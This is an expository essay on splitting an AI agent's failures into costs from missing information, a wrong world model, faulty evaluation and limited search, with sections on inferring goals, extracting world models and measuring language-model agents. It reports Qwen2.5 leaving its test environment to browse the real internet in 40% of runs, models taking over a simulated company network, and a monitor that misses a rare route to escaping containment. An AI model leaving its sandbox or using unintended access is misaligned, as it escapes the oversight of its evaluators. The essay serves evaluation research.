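The last row uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, so W is log₂ of the sum of the squared success rates. For the actual values, that sum is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 1, or 1.3125.

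Both summaries make the evaluation cost look small. It is 0.25 for gold but averages 0.083 across the three goals, because the agent misjudges only one of them. In bits, the evaluation cost is 0.193, compared with 0.396 for the information cost and 0.604 for the model cost. For a reader who cares mainly about gold, the first row of the table is more useful than either summary.

### Which costs can be negative

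Let S(π) be the real success rate of policy π for some goal, and Ŝ(π) the success rate that the agent's world model predicts. The observation-limited value is the highest S(π) of any policy that depends only on observations. The model-limited value is S(π̂), where π̂ is the policy with the highest Ŝ(π).

The loss from missing information can't be negative. In each state, a policy that depends only on observations does at most as well as the best plan for that state, so its average over the states is at most that of an agent that always knows the best plan.

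The model cost can't be negative either. π̂ is a policy that depends only on observations, so its real success rate can't exceed that of the best such policy.

The evaluation cost can be negative, because π̂ is best only according to the agent's world model, and another policy may do better in the real world. If the world model is correct, π̂ is the best policy and the evaluation cost can't be negative. In either case, the sum of the model and evaluation costs can't be negative, because the agent's actual policy also depends only on its observations.

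If an agent gets the gold 90% of the time over a long run of trials, the evaluator has probably overlooked something the agent can observe, such as a draught under the door with the coal.

### The value of perfect information

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the information cost is what decision theorists call the *expected value of perfect information*. This is the average value of choosing after learning the true state, minus the value of the best choice without learning it. Without the sign, perfect information would be worth 0.5 to an agent that wants the gold. The sign already provides 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.2. If the gold is worth £1,000, an agent that has seen the sign should pay at most £200 to find out for certain where it is.

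The same calculation works when some mistakes are worse than others. Wu and colleagues describe a person who has to decide whether to salt a car park. The person loses 100 points if it freezes and they haven't salted, and 10 points if they salt unnecessarily. The chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, depending on how uncertain the day's temperature is, and these four kinds of day are equally common. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, the person should salt on the two riskier kinds of day, and the average loss falls to 5.69.

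The chart is therefore worth 2.27 points a day, and perfect information would be worth another 5.69. Someone who loses 6 points a day with the chart is using it almost perfectly, because most of that loss comes from uncertainty about the weather. They would look much worse if measured against perfect information.

### The cost of planning with a wrong model

The model cost also has counterparts in stochastic programming, the mathematics of planning under uncertainty. Birge's *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (1982) studies the loss from planning as if every uncertain quantity were certain to take its average value. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) reproduces the standard proof that neither this loss nor the expected value of perfect information can be negative.

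Maggioni, Cagnolari and Bertazzi, in *The Value of the Right Distribution in Stochastic Programming*, generalise this to planning with any wrong probability distribution. In their example, a retailer must order stock before knowing the demand, and pays for both leftover stock and shortages. Demand is actually spread evenly between zero and some maximum, but the retailer's guessed distribution makes low demand more likely. The order that is best under the guess costs at most 28% more than the order that is actually best, whatever the prices. A badly wrong model can therefore add fairly little to costs if the decision isn't very sensitive to it.

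Reinforcement-learning theorists have related the cost to the size of the model's error. Suppose an agent acts for H steps in a Markov decision process, earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and knows the rewards. Suppose also that its model puts at most a share d of the probability on the wrong next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

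B = H − (1 − (1 − d)^H) / d.

This is because the model and reality still agree on at least a share (1 − d)^t of the probability after t steps. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the agent thinks the machine has a probability d of breaking permanently after each step. The agent then underestimates the machine's value by exactly B.

An agent that plans with the wrong model can lose at most 2B in value. The loss is largest when the model undervalues the best policy by B and overvalues another by B, and the agent therefore chooses the other. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a bound of the same form for discounted rewards.

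The bound applies to the two doors if the direction of the sign is part of the state. There are two steps. The agent earns nothing in the first, before it opens a door, and earns 1 in the second if it has the gold. It gives the sign a 50% chance of being right when the true chance is 80%, so d is 0.3. B is then 2 − (1 − 0.49)/0.3, or 0.3, and the model cost is at most 0.6. The model cost is 0.3 when the agent settles its tie with a coin toss, and would be 0.6 if it always opened the door the sign doesn't point to.

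Small errors can add up to a large loss over many steps. If d is 1% and the agent acts for 100 steps, B is about 36.6, so the loss from model error could be as high as 73 out of a possible 100. This is a worst case, and an agent whose errors don't affect its choices loses nothing.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose another agent reads the sign backwards, so it thinks the sign points to the coal 80% of the time. It also mistakes coal for gold in its evaluation: when someone gives it the goal of getting gold, it assigns the high value to coal. This agent looks for coal, opens the door the sign points to, and gets the gold 80% of the time. Correcting only one of its errors would make it much less successful:

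| | Values gold, as asked | Values coal instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign correctly | 80% | 20% |
| Reads the sign backwards | 20% | 80% |

Its observation-limited value is 0.8, its model-limited value is 0.2 and its actual value is 0.8. The model cost is therefore 0.6 and the evaluation cost is −0.6. Sun and colleagues also allow for negative values in their measure, and in one of their tasks the part that corresponds to the evaluation cost was negative.

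Economists call this a problem of the second best. When a system has several faults, correcting one may make things worse. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applies the idea to people whose biases offset each other. For example, someone who tends to put off hard work might start a useful project only because they are overconfident about it. Besharov concludes that even correcting every known bias has ambiguous effects if unknown biases remain.

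Cancelling errors may not be rare in agents that learn by trial and error. If the only feedback is whether the agent got the gold, an agent with both errors does as well as one with neither. If it also mistakes gold for coal when asked for coal, it gets the coal 80% of the time too, so testing it on that goal won't expose the errors. But if someone tells the agent where the gold is, it also knows where the coal is, so it always opens the coal door and its success rate at getting the gold falls from 80% to zero.

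Upper bounds on an agent's loss don't allow for such cancellation. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the loss of an agent that simulates the result of each action and then evaluates it. The bound is twice the sum of the simulation error and the evaluation error. That is sensible for a guarantee, because the errors might reinforce each other, but it doesn't show how much each contributes to the loss in a particular case.

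### Averaging over orders

The agent with cancelling errors shows that the loss attributed to each error depends on the order of correction. The four-stage measure corrects the evaluation first, which lowers the success rate from 80% to 20%, and then the world model, which raises it back to 80%. The evaluation error therefore looks helpful and the model error looks harmful. Correcting the world model first reverses this, and neither order is more natural.

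The *Shapley value* is a standard way to avoid choosing an order. It was designed to divide the gains from a joint project among its members. If the members join one at a time, each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all the possible orders. Here the members are the corrections. Correcting the world model lowers the success rate by 0.6 if it comes first and raises it by 0.6 if it comes second, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of correcting the evaluation.

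The Shapley value must assign each correction a share of zero here. The shares always add up to the total change, which is zero because the agent succeeds 80% of the time both before and after the two corrections. The Shapley value also assigns equal shares to corrections that make the same difference in every combination, as these two do. But reporting that neither error reduces the agent's success would be badly misleading when the agent has both the sign and the goal wrong. The table of all four combinations is more informative.

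The order of correction also matters for the original agent, whose errors don't cancel. Its success rate for gold is 0.25. This would rise to 0.4 if the agent understood the sign but still walked away half the time, to 0.5 if it always tried but still thought the sign was random, and to 0.8 if it had neither fault. The loss due to the world model is therefore 0.3 if one corrects the evaluation first, but only 0.15 if one corrects the world model first.

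One can treat missing information as a third fault and correct it by telling the agent where the gold is. Averaging over all six orders then gives quite a different result from the stages:

| Fault | Cost in stages | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Wrong world model | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Faulty evaluation | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The wrong world model goes from the most damaging fault to the least damaging. Correcting the agent's belief about the sign adds nothing in the three orders where the information comes first, because the agent already knows where the gold is. The faulty evaluation becomes more damaging because walking away loses more when the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

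Neither column gives the effect of making a single change to the agent as it is. Telling it where the gold is would raise its success rate by 0.25, explaining the sign would raise it by 0.15, and correcting its evaluation would raise it by 0.25. Someone who wants to know the effect of one leaked fact should calculate it directly. The stages are more useful for describing how far the agent is from the best that its situation and its evidence allow.

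### A stage for search

In the four stages, we assume that the agent finds the best policy according to its world model. To allow for limited search, we can add a *search-limited value* between the model-limited and actual values. This is the real success rate of the policy the agent would find by searching in the time available, if it evaluated options correctly for the goal. The drop from the model-limited value to the search-limited value is the *search loss*.

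The extra stage separates the two strangers at the safe. Suppose each has five minutes and can enter only one code. For the stranger with the scrambled code on a slip of paper, the full-information, observation-limited and model-limited values are all 1, and the search-limited value is 0.3, the chance of finding the code in time. For the stranger without the slip, the full-information value is also 1, but the observation-limited value is one in a million.

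The search cost can be negative if the world model is wrong, for the same reason as the evaluation cost. An agent that thinks the sign usually points to the coal might run out of time before working out that it should open the other door. If it then opens a door at random, it gets the gold 50% of the time instead of 20%.

Without this stage, the loss attributed to evaluation includes any loss from poor search. It also includes any loss from failing to act on a correct judgement, as when the man can't bring himself to take a red sweet. So it is safer to treat this figure as whatever loss the other stages don't explain, until there is direct evidence that the evaluation is at fault.

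### Whose goal counts?

Calling an evaluation faulty requires a standard to judge it by. So far, the measure has used a goal someone assigned to the agent, as Sun and colleagues do when they state in the prompt how bad each mistake is. The alternative is to use the agent's own goal.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, take the second approach. They estimate what an agent believes about the current state from its internal activity, and infer how much it values each state from its choices. They then split the agent's expected loss into two parts. The *belief-action gap* is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action given the agent's beliefs. The rest is the value of perfect information about the state. Neither part can be negative, because both use the same beliefs and values. But if the agent's beliefs are wrong, neither part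 measures how much those errors worsen real outcomes.

The verdict on the agent with cancelling errors depends on the standard. By its own beliefs and values, the agent chooses correctly. It wants coal and opens the door that it thinks has an 80% chance of hiding coal, so its belief–action gap is zero. If we keep its beliefs but judge its choice by the goal of getting gold, the gap is 0.6, because it opens a door that it thinks has only a 20% chance of hiding gold. If we also replace its beliefs with the true probabilities, the loss is zero again.

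An assigned goal is a better standard for measuring an agent's power than the agent's own goal. The agent's own goal is more useful for predicting what it will do next, but it can make almost any behaviour look faultless. If an agent always walks away, one can infer that it likes walking away, and by that standard it never makes a mistake.

The drawback of assigning goals is that the agent may not adopt them. The original agent walks away from the gold half the time, which might be because it doesn't see that the goal requires gold, or because it refuses to pursue the goal. If it is refusing, the evaluation cost of 0.25 measures unwillingness and shouldn't count against the agent's power. As with Jack and the limousine, changing the incentives can help to tell the two apart. Suppose the agent wants coal, and someone offers it a sack of coal in return for the gold. If it then tries for the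 gold every time, its success rate rises to 0.5, and the evaluation cost was due to what the agent wanted.

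## Whether the parts can be recovered from behaviour

An agent that always opens the door the sign points away from gets the gold 20% of the time. It may want the gold and misread the sign, or it may read the sign correctly and want the coal. Both explanations predict the same choice on every trial, so an observer can't tell from the agent's choices which is right. Calculating a model cost or an evaluation cost for a real agent requires solving this problem first.

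### Any behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes everything that determines how the person acts on R, including biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The setting favours the observer, who knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation.

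Even so, for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that makes them fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Here are three pairs that fit the agent at the doors:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always opens the door opposite the sign.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the opposite door and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
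- The agent gets −1 for opening the opposite door and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these explanations, silly as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three silly pairs needs only a few more instructions than the policy, so all three are close to the minimum.

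Reversing both parts of a pair also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues R fairly well from one who pursues the opposite of R equally badly. This is a problem for a machine that tries to help someone by working out what they want. If it can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss.

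Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less rigorously, that a sensible account of a person is longer than the silly ones. It must include how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. But the problem of reversed pairs remains even if the sensible account is short.

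### Assumptions about the planner

People constantly infer what others want from what they do, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out the task, but it does mean that the assumptions must be justified separately.

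Systematic mistakes violate the common assumption that people usually choose the better option and make only random mistakes. If an agent reads a sign backwards and therefore chooses coal every time, an observer who expects only random mistakes will wrongly conclude that it wants coal.

Someone who tests an AI system is in a better position, because they can assign it different goals and see how its policy changes. Suppose the agent opens the opposite door when asked for gold. The tester can also ask for coal, or make the doors out of glass and ask for gold again:

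| Explanation | Asked for coal, ordinary doors | Asked for gold, glass doors |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the sign | Opens the door the sign points to | Gets the gold |
| It always wants coal | Opens the opposite door | Gets the coal |
| It confuses the words "gold" and "coal" | Opens the door the sign points to | Gets the coal |
| It opens the opposite door whatever happens | Opens the opposite door | Gets the gold only when the sign is wrong |

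No two rows are the same, so these two extra tests are enough to choose between the four explanations, but they don't rule out every other explanation. An assigned goal is another input to the agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies equally to the larger policy that takes both instructions and observations. For example, the agent may want something else and follow instructions only because that helps it get what it wants. The tester still has to assume that the agent adopts the assigned goal or has some reason to act as if it did.

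### What bets reveal

Economists face a similar problem, and they usually find out what someone believes by offering bets. An agent that would rather have £10 if the gold is on the left than £10 if it is on the right presumably thinks the left is more likely. This inference requires £10 to be worth the same to the agent in both cases.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out what happens when it isn't. The expected utility of an act f is

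Σ μ(s) u_s(f(s)),

where μ(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, f(s) is what the act yields in that state, and u_s is the agent's utility function in that state. Now replace μ with any other probabilities μ̃ that rule out none of the states, and multiply each u_s by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Every term in the sum stays the same, so the two descriptions predict the same choice between any two acts.

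Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she might value money nine times as much if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. In that case, the same indifference implies that she thinks his chance is 50%.

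Sometimes a person's bets are inconsistent, which shows that his beliefs can't be read directly from them. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and x units of money are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event with a 10% probability that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the 10% event, which is worth 10 to him, while the bet on her death is worth 5. For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, which is worth 1.5, while the other bet is worth 0.9. Which event he seems to think more likely therefore depends on the size of the prize. The choices of the woman in Tsakas's example are perfectly consistent, so the problem can't be detected from them in this way.

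Baccelli concludes that a complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as what Mr Smith would prefer under various hypothetical probabilities. Tsakas uses only choices but adds something to bet on that the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the husband joins a trial with an even chance of getting a drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. The tester can therefore trust her bets on which one it was, made separately for the case in which he recovers and the case in which he doesn't. If these bets show that she would give the placebo a 25% probability after a recovery and a 67% probability otherwise, she must believe that he has a 20% chance of recovering with the placebo and a 60% chance with the drug.

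Clinical trials are not always available, but Tsakas (2022) points out in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that evidence of uncertain reliability can serve the same purpose. At the two doors, the tester could toss a coin to choose between the normal 80% sign and one that points at random. After both doors have opened, the agent bets on which sign it saw. If the sign pointed to the gold, the probability that it was the normal one is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. An agent that understands the sign but wants coal will therefore bet on the normal sign. An agent that reads the sign backwards thinks the normal one points to the gold only 20% of the time, so it puts the probability at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, and bets on the random sign.

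The tester doesn't need to know which door the agent was hoping for, but still has to assume that the agent wants to win the bet, updates its beliefs properly and doesn't care which sign it saw. These assumptions are also untested, but they are much easier to defend than the assumption that the agent doesn't care where the gold is.

### Extracting a world model

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that a tester who sets an agent's goals can calculate approximately how the environment works by querying the agent's policy, provided the agent is good at achieving those goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its probabilities do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always responds in the same way to the same history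 and goal.

Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ measures the agent's regret, or how far it may fall short of the best policy.

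#### How the extraction works

Suppose the two-door room resets after every attempt, and the tester wants to know the probability p that opening the door the sign points to yields gold. The tester adds a red button and a blue button, and asks the agent to press one and then follow the sign 100 times. The agent succeeds if it pressed red and finds gold at most k times, or if it pressed blue and finds gold more than k times. After the button press, success depends only on luck, so a good agent chooses the button that gives it the better chance of success.

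The tester asks again with different values of k. If p is 0.8, a perfect agent presses blue for every k up to 79 and red from 80 onwards, so the tester estimates p as 80/100. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, but it must first switch at a k from 78 to 82. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state gives a model of the whole environment.

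Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Following the sign 100 times takes a goal of depth 201, because each attempt adds two steps, an action and its result, and pressing the button adds one more. At that depth, the error bound for a P of 0.8 is 0.04 for a perfect agent, 0.057 if δ is 0.5 and 0.13 if δ is 0.9. Making the goals 100 times as deep divides these bounds by ten. So if an agent's success rate stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible for very deep goals, its policy must encode an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails.

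Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003 even for a perfect agent. That is larger than P itself, so the tester can't tell whether the policy reflects the event. An agent can do well on all these goals without knowing about an unlikely way to escape containment.

In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was of no use. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the environment in practice, at least when the environment is small.

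#### Short-sighted agents

The theorem does not help with agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would work either, because a policy can be perfect for all such goals whatever the probabilities are. In the door example, an agent that wants gold on a single attempt should follow the sign whether the sign is right 55% or 95% of the time. Its choice shows which door it ranks higher but not by how much. The tester can learn more only by setting longer goals.

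The longer goals can be fairly simple. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a choice between two sequences is enough. For example, the tester can offer a choice between finding gold r times in a row and finding coal once. If p is 0.8, the probability is 0.21 for seven golds, 0.17 for eight, and 0.2 for one coal. A perfect agent will choose seven golds over the coal but not eight, and from these two choices alone the tester can infer that p is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

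#### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly, if δ is below 0.5. Above that, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a fair coin and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its answers would reveal nothing.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent needs to know the probabilities only to make its first choice well. After that, if it has unlimited time, it can act at random until it has made the required attempts. The result may fail if delay is penalised.

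Recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. Suppose the agent has a sign to go by but never finds out whether it has gold or coal. It needs to know how reliable the sign is if its goal is to have gold, but it may not if its goal is to receive a certain observation. A tester who can score only the agent's observations may therefore learn little about what the agent knows of the world beyond them.

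### Two out of three

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two older problems. Planning starts with a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and a world model and tries to recover the goal. Their own procedure starts with a policy and many goals and recovers a model of the world. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect, each inference also needs an assumption about how the agent plans:

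| Known | Assumed about the agent | What one can recover |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | How it plans | Its policy |
| Policy and world model | It plans well with that model | Its goal, given enough environments |
| Policy and many goals | It succeeds nearly as often as possible | How the world works |
| Policy and many goals | It does nearly as well as possible by its own world model | Its own world model |

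The difference between the last two rows matters for measuring power. In the button test, an agent that thinks the sign points at random would switch at 50 instead of 80, so when k is 65 it would press red and almost certainly fail. This violates the theorem's condition on success, so the tester can't use the switch at 50 to learn about the real sign. But the switch does show what the agent believes, which the tester needs to know to calculate the model cost.

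Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers an agent's own world model if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. A tester can check the condition in the third row by comparing the agent's success rate with the best possible rate, which they can work out from the environment. They can't check the condition in the fourth row this way, because an agent with a false model may fail often even if it plans perfectly. The assumption is therefore hardest to test for the agents whose errors one most wants to identify.

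### What a tester can change

Behaviour becomes more informative when the tester deliberately changes something and compares the agent's success before and after. The main things to change are the goal, the information and the tools:

| Change | Example | Likely reason if success rises |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Offer coal in exchange for the gold | The agent was unwilling |
| Information about the state | Say which door hides the gold | It lacked evidence or misread it |
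| Information about how things work | Explain that the sign is right 80% of the time | Its world model was wrong |
| A finished plan | Spell out the steps that recover the code from the slip | It couldn't find the plan |
| Tools for thinking | Allow more time or a faster computer | Its search was too limited |
| Tools for acting | Provide a key to a locked door | It was physically unable |

A rise in success is easier to interpret than the lack of one, because an agent may ignore a true statement about the gold if it doesn't believe it, or ignore a key if it doesn't know what the key is for. To test physical capability alone, the tester can control the agent's actions directly and see whether any sequence works. Since two errors can cancel each other out, the tester should also try the changes together.

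Each row needs its own control. Adding a sentence about the gold's location to the agent's instructions also draws attention to gold, which might change what the agent tries to do. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

### Reading internal states

Looking inside an agent can separate explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if he had the one hand that beats it, and she decides to call. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his play that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate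 it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Anyone who could read the code could tell which version it was, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that.

A neural network's internal activity isn't labelled with what it represents, so researchers often train a *probe*, a separate small model that predicts some fact about the world from that activity. They can then alter the activity and check whether the agent behaves as if the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe may detect knowledge that an agent plans too badly to use, which a method based on behaviour can miss. But they note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the probe or partly in both. A probe may also need retraining when the agent or its environment changes. Their own procedure relies on behaviour, so it works even if the developer keeps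 the network's internals secret.

In the two-door case, a tester could train a probe while the doors are glass and the agent can see where the gold is, then apply it when only the sign is visible. If the sign points left and the probe indicates that the gold is on the right, the agent is probably misreading the sign. However, the probe may have learned to detect which door the agent is about to open, in which case it adds nothing to watching the agent. The tester can reduce this risk by asking for gold on some training trials and coal on others, so that the gold's location no longer predicts the agent's choice.

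An agent's beliefs are one of the quantities that its choices alone don't determine. They can be read from internal activity, as Okcu and colleagues do to measure the belief–action gap. But any values then inferred from the agent's choices depend on the accuracy of that reading, because a misread belief makes the same choice look like evidence of a different preference.

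## Measurements on language-model agents

Language models are convenient for tests like these because a tester can give one a new goal in a sentence, add or remove a tool, and run the same task hundreds of times. Most experiments so far change or score one component, though which one is often debatable. The most detailed experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the methods will probably remain useful for longer than the scores.

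### Influence on the environment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much a model's actions affect what happens later. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The measure is based on how the agent actually acts, whereas ordinary empowerment is a maximum over all the ways it could act. Like the actual empowerment described earlier, effective empowerment is therefore zero for an agent that always clicks the same link, even if another link would open a different page.

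In a small game, one can estimate effective empowerment by counting how often each state follows each action. Counting fails with ordinary text, because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains neural networks to pick out the observation that really came later in a run from a set that also includes observations from other runs. The networks do this once with only the current observation o to go on, and once with the agent's action a as well. They give each candidate o′ a score for how well it fits, and the estimate is the average of

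φ(o, a)·ψ(o′) − φ(o)·ψ(o′),

where φ and ψ are the networks and o′ is the observation that really came later. In words, this is how much the action improves a prediction of the future. The estimate is approximate and sometimes comes out negative, which true mutual information never does.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text games small enough that they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes in it. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves disks between three rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94. When the wording of the observations varied, EELMA's typical error in the grid game was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

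They then gave four models tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When they pooled all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is correlated with reward even more weakly.

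Some of the high empowerment scores came from influence that didn't help with the task. On one site, Qwen2.5 left the test environment in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment. In a set of retail customer-service tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 all succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the smaller ones had more empowerment because they invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Unlike the switchboard described earlier, where people had a lot of empowerment but no success, these tasks weren't designed to make the measure fail.

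### Changing what the agent can reach

The grid game also isolates physical capability. GPT-4o-mini played three versions of it. In the first, immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares. The second had an open route between the boxes, and in the third, the agent could push the boxes that surrounded it. Effective empowerment was lowest in the first version and highest in the third. Since the model was the same in all three, the difference must come from what the environment allowed.

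An agent may use only part of the control that its environment allows. Song and colleagues made both games harder by adding movable boxes or disks, and compared the agents' effective empowerment with ordinary empowerment, which is the maximum it can reach. As the games got harder, the agents' share of this maximum fell, and so did their rewards. The rules hadn't changed, so the agents were making worse use of the control they had.

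In another of their experiments, on permissions, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to use a website's administration panel. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. It failed without that memory, and so did GPT-4o-mini. All three agents could physically reach the hidden page, so the difference in results came from memory and skill. EELMA also gave a higher score to typing valid login details (0.27 bits on average) than to typing invalid ones (−0.09 bits). A monitor could use such a jump to detect when an agent gains access to something, without a list of everything it might gain access to.

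Changing an agent's tools doesn't always change its physical capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. With a custom adapter, it scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The adapter apparently preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, based on a description by MindStudio, a software vendor. If so, the available moves were the same in both tests, and the extra 37 points came from better memory. Which score is right depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the agent. The model alone and the model with the adapter are different agents, and people who use the model in a product that preserves its reasoning are using the second.

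Access to a computer network is a clearer case of physical capability. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the models had to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. But a setup error let both models start with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. The results show great skill once inside, but they leave open whether the models could have got in. The institute plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Comparing the same model's success from the two positions would show how much the access helps.

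### Parts of a task and the whole task

An agent may have every ability a task requires and still not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

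Everitt and colleagues first gave each model only part of the task, estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors like these for every block and builds a tower from the two that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it estimates as well during the whole task as it does when estimating is all it has to do. They define *goal-directedness* as

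GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random),

where "actual" is the model's average result, "predicted" is the result of the simulation, and "random" is the result of acting at random. With five blocks, two random ones make a 15 cm tower on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's estimates are good enough for 17.4 cm but it builds towers of only 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. A model that is bad at estimating but always does its best scores 1.

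Harder tasks had more parts. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it could calculate their heights, and how well it picked the best one. Another task also required building the towers. To make this task harder, the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

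Most models did worse on the full task than their performance on its parts predicted, especially when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the prediction. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

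The height estimates also test the model's beliefs about the state, and Everitt and colleagues score these estimates separately from the model's success at building towers. The estimates are weaker evidence of whether the model understands how its environment works, because the instructions already explain that measurements are noisy and that repeating them helps. The study was not designed to find errors in this part of an agent's world model, such as the false belief that one measurement is enough.

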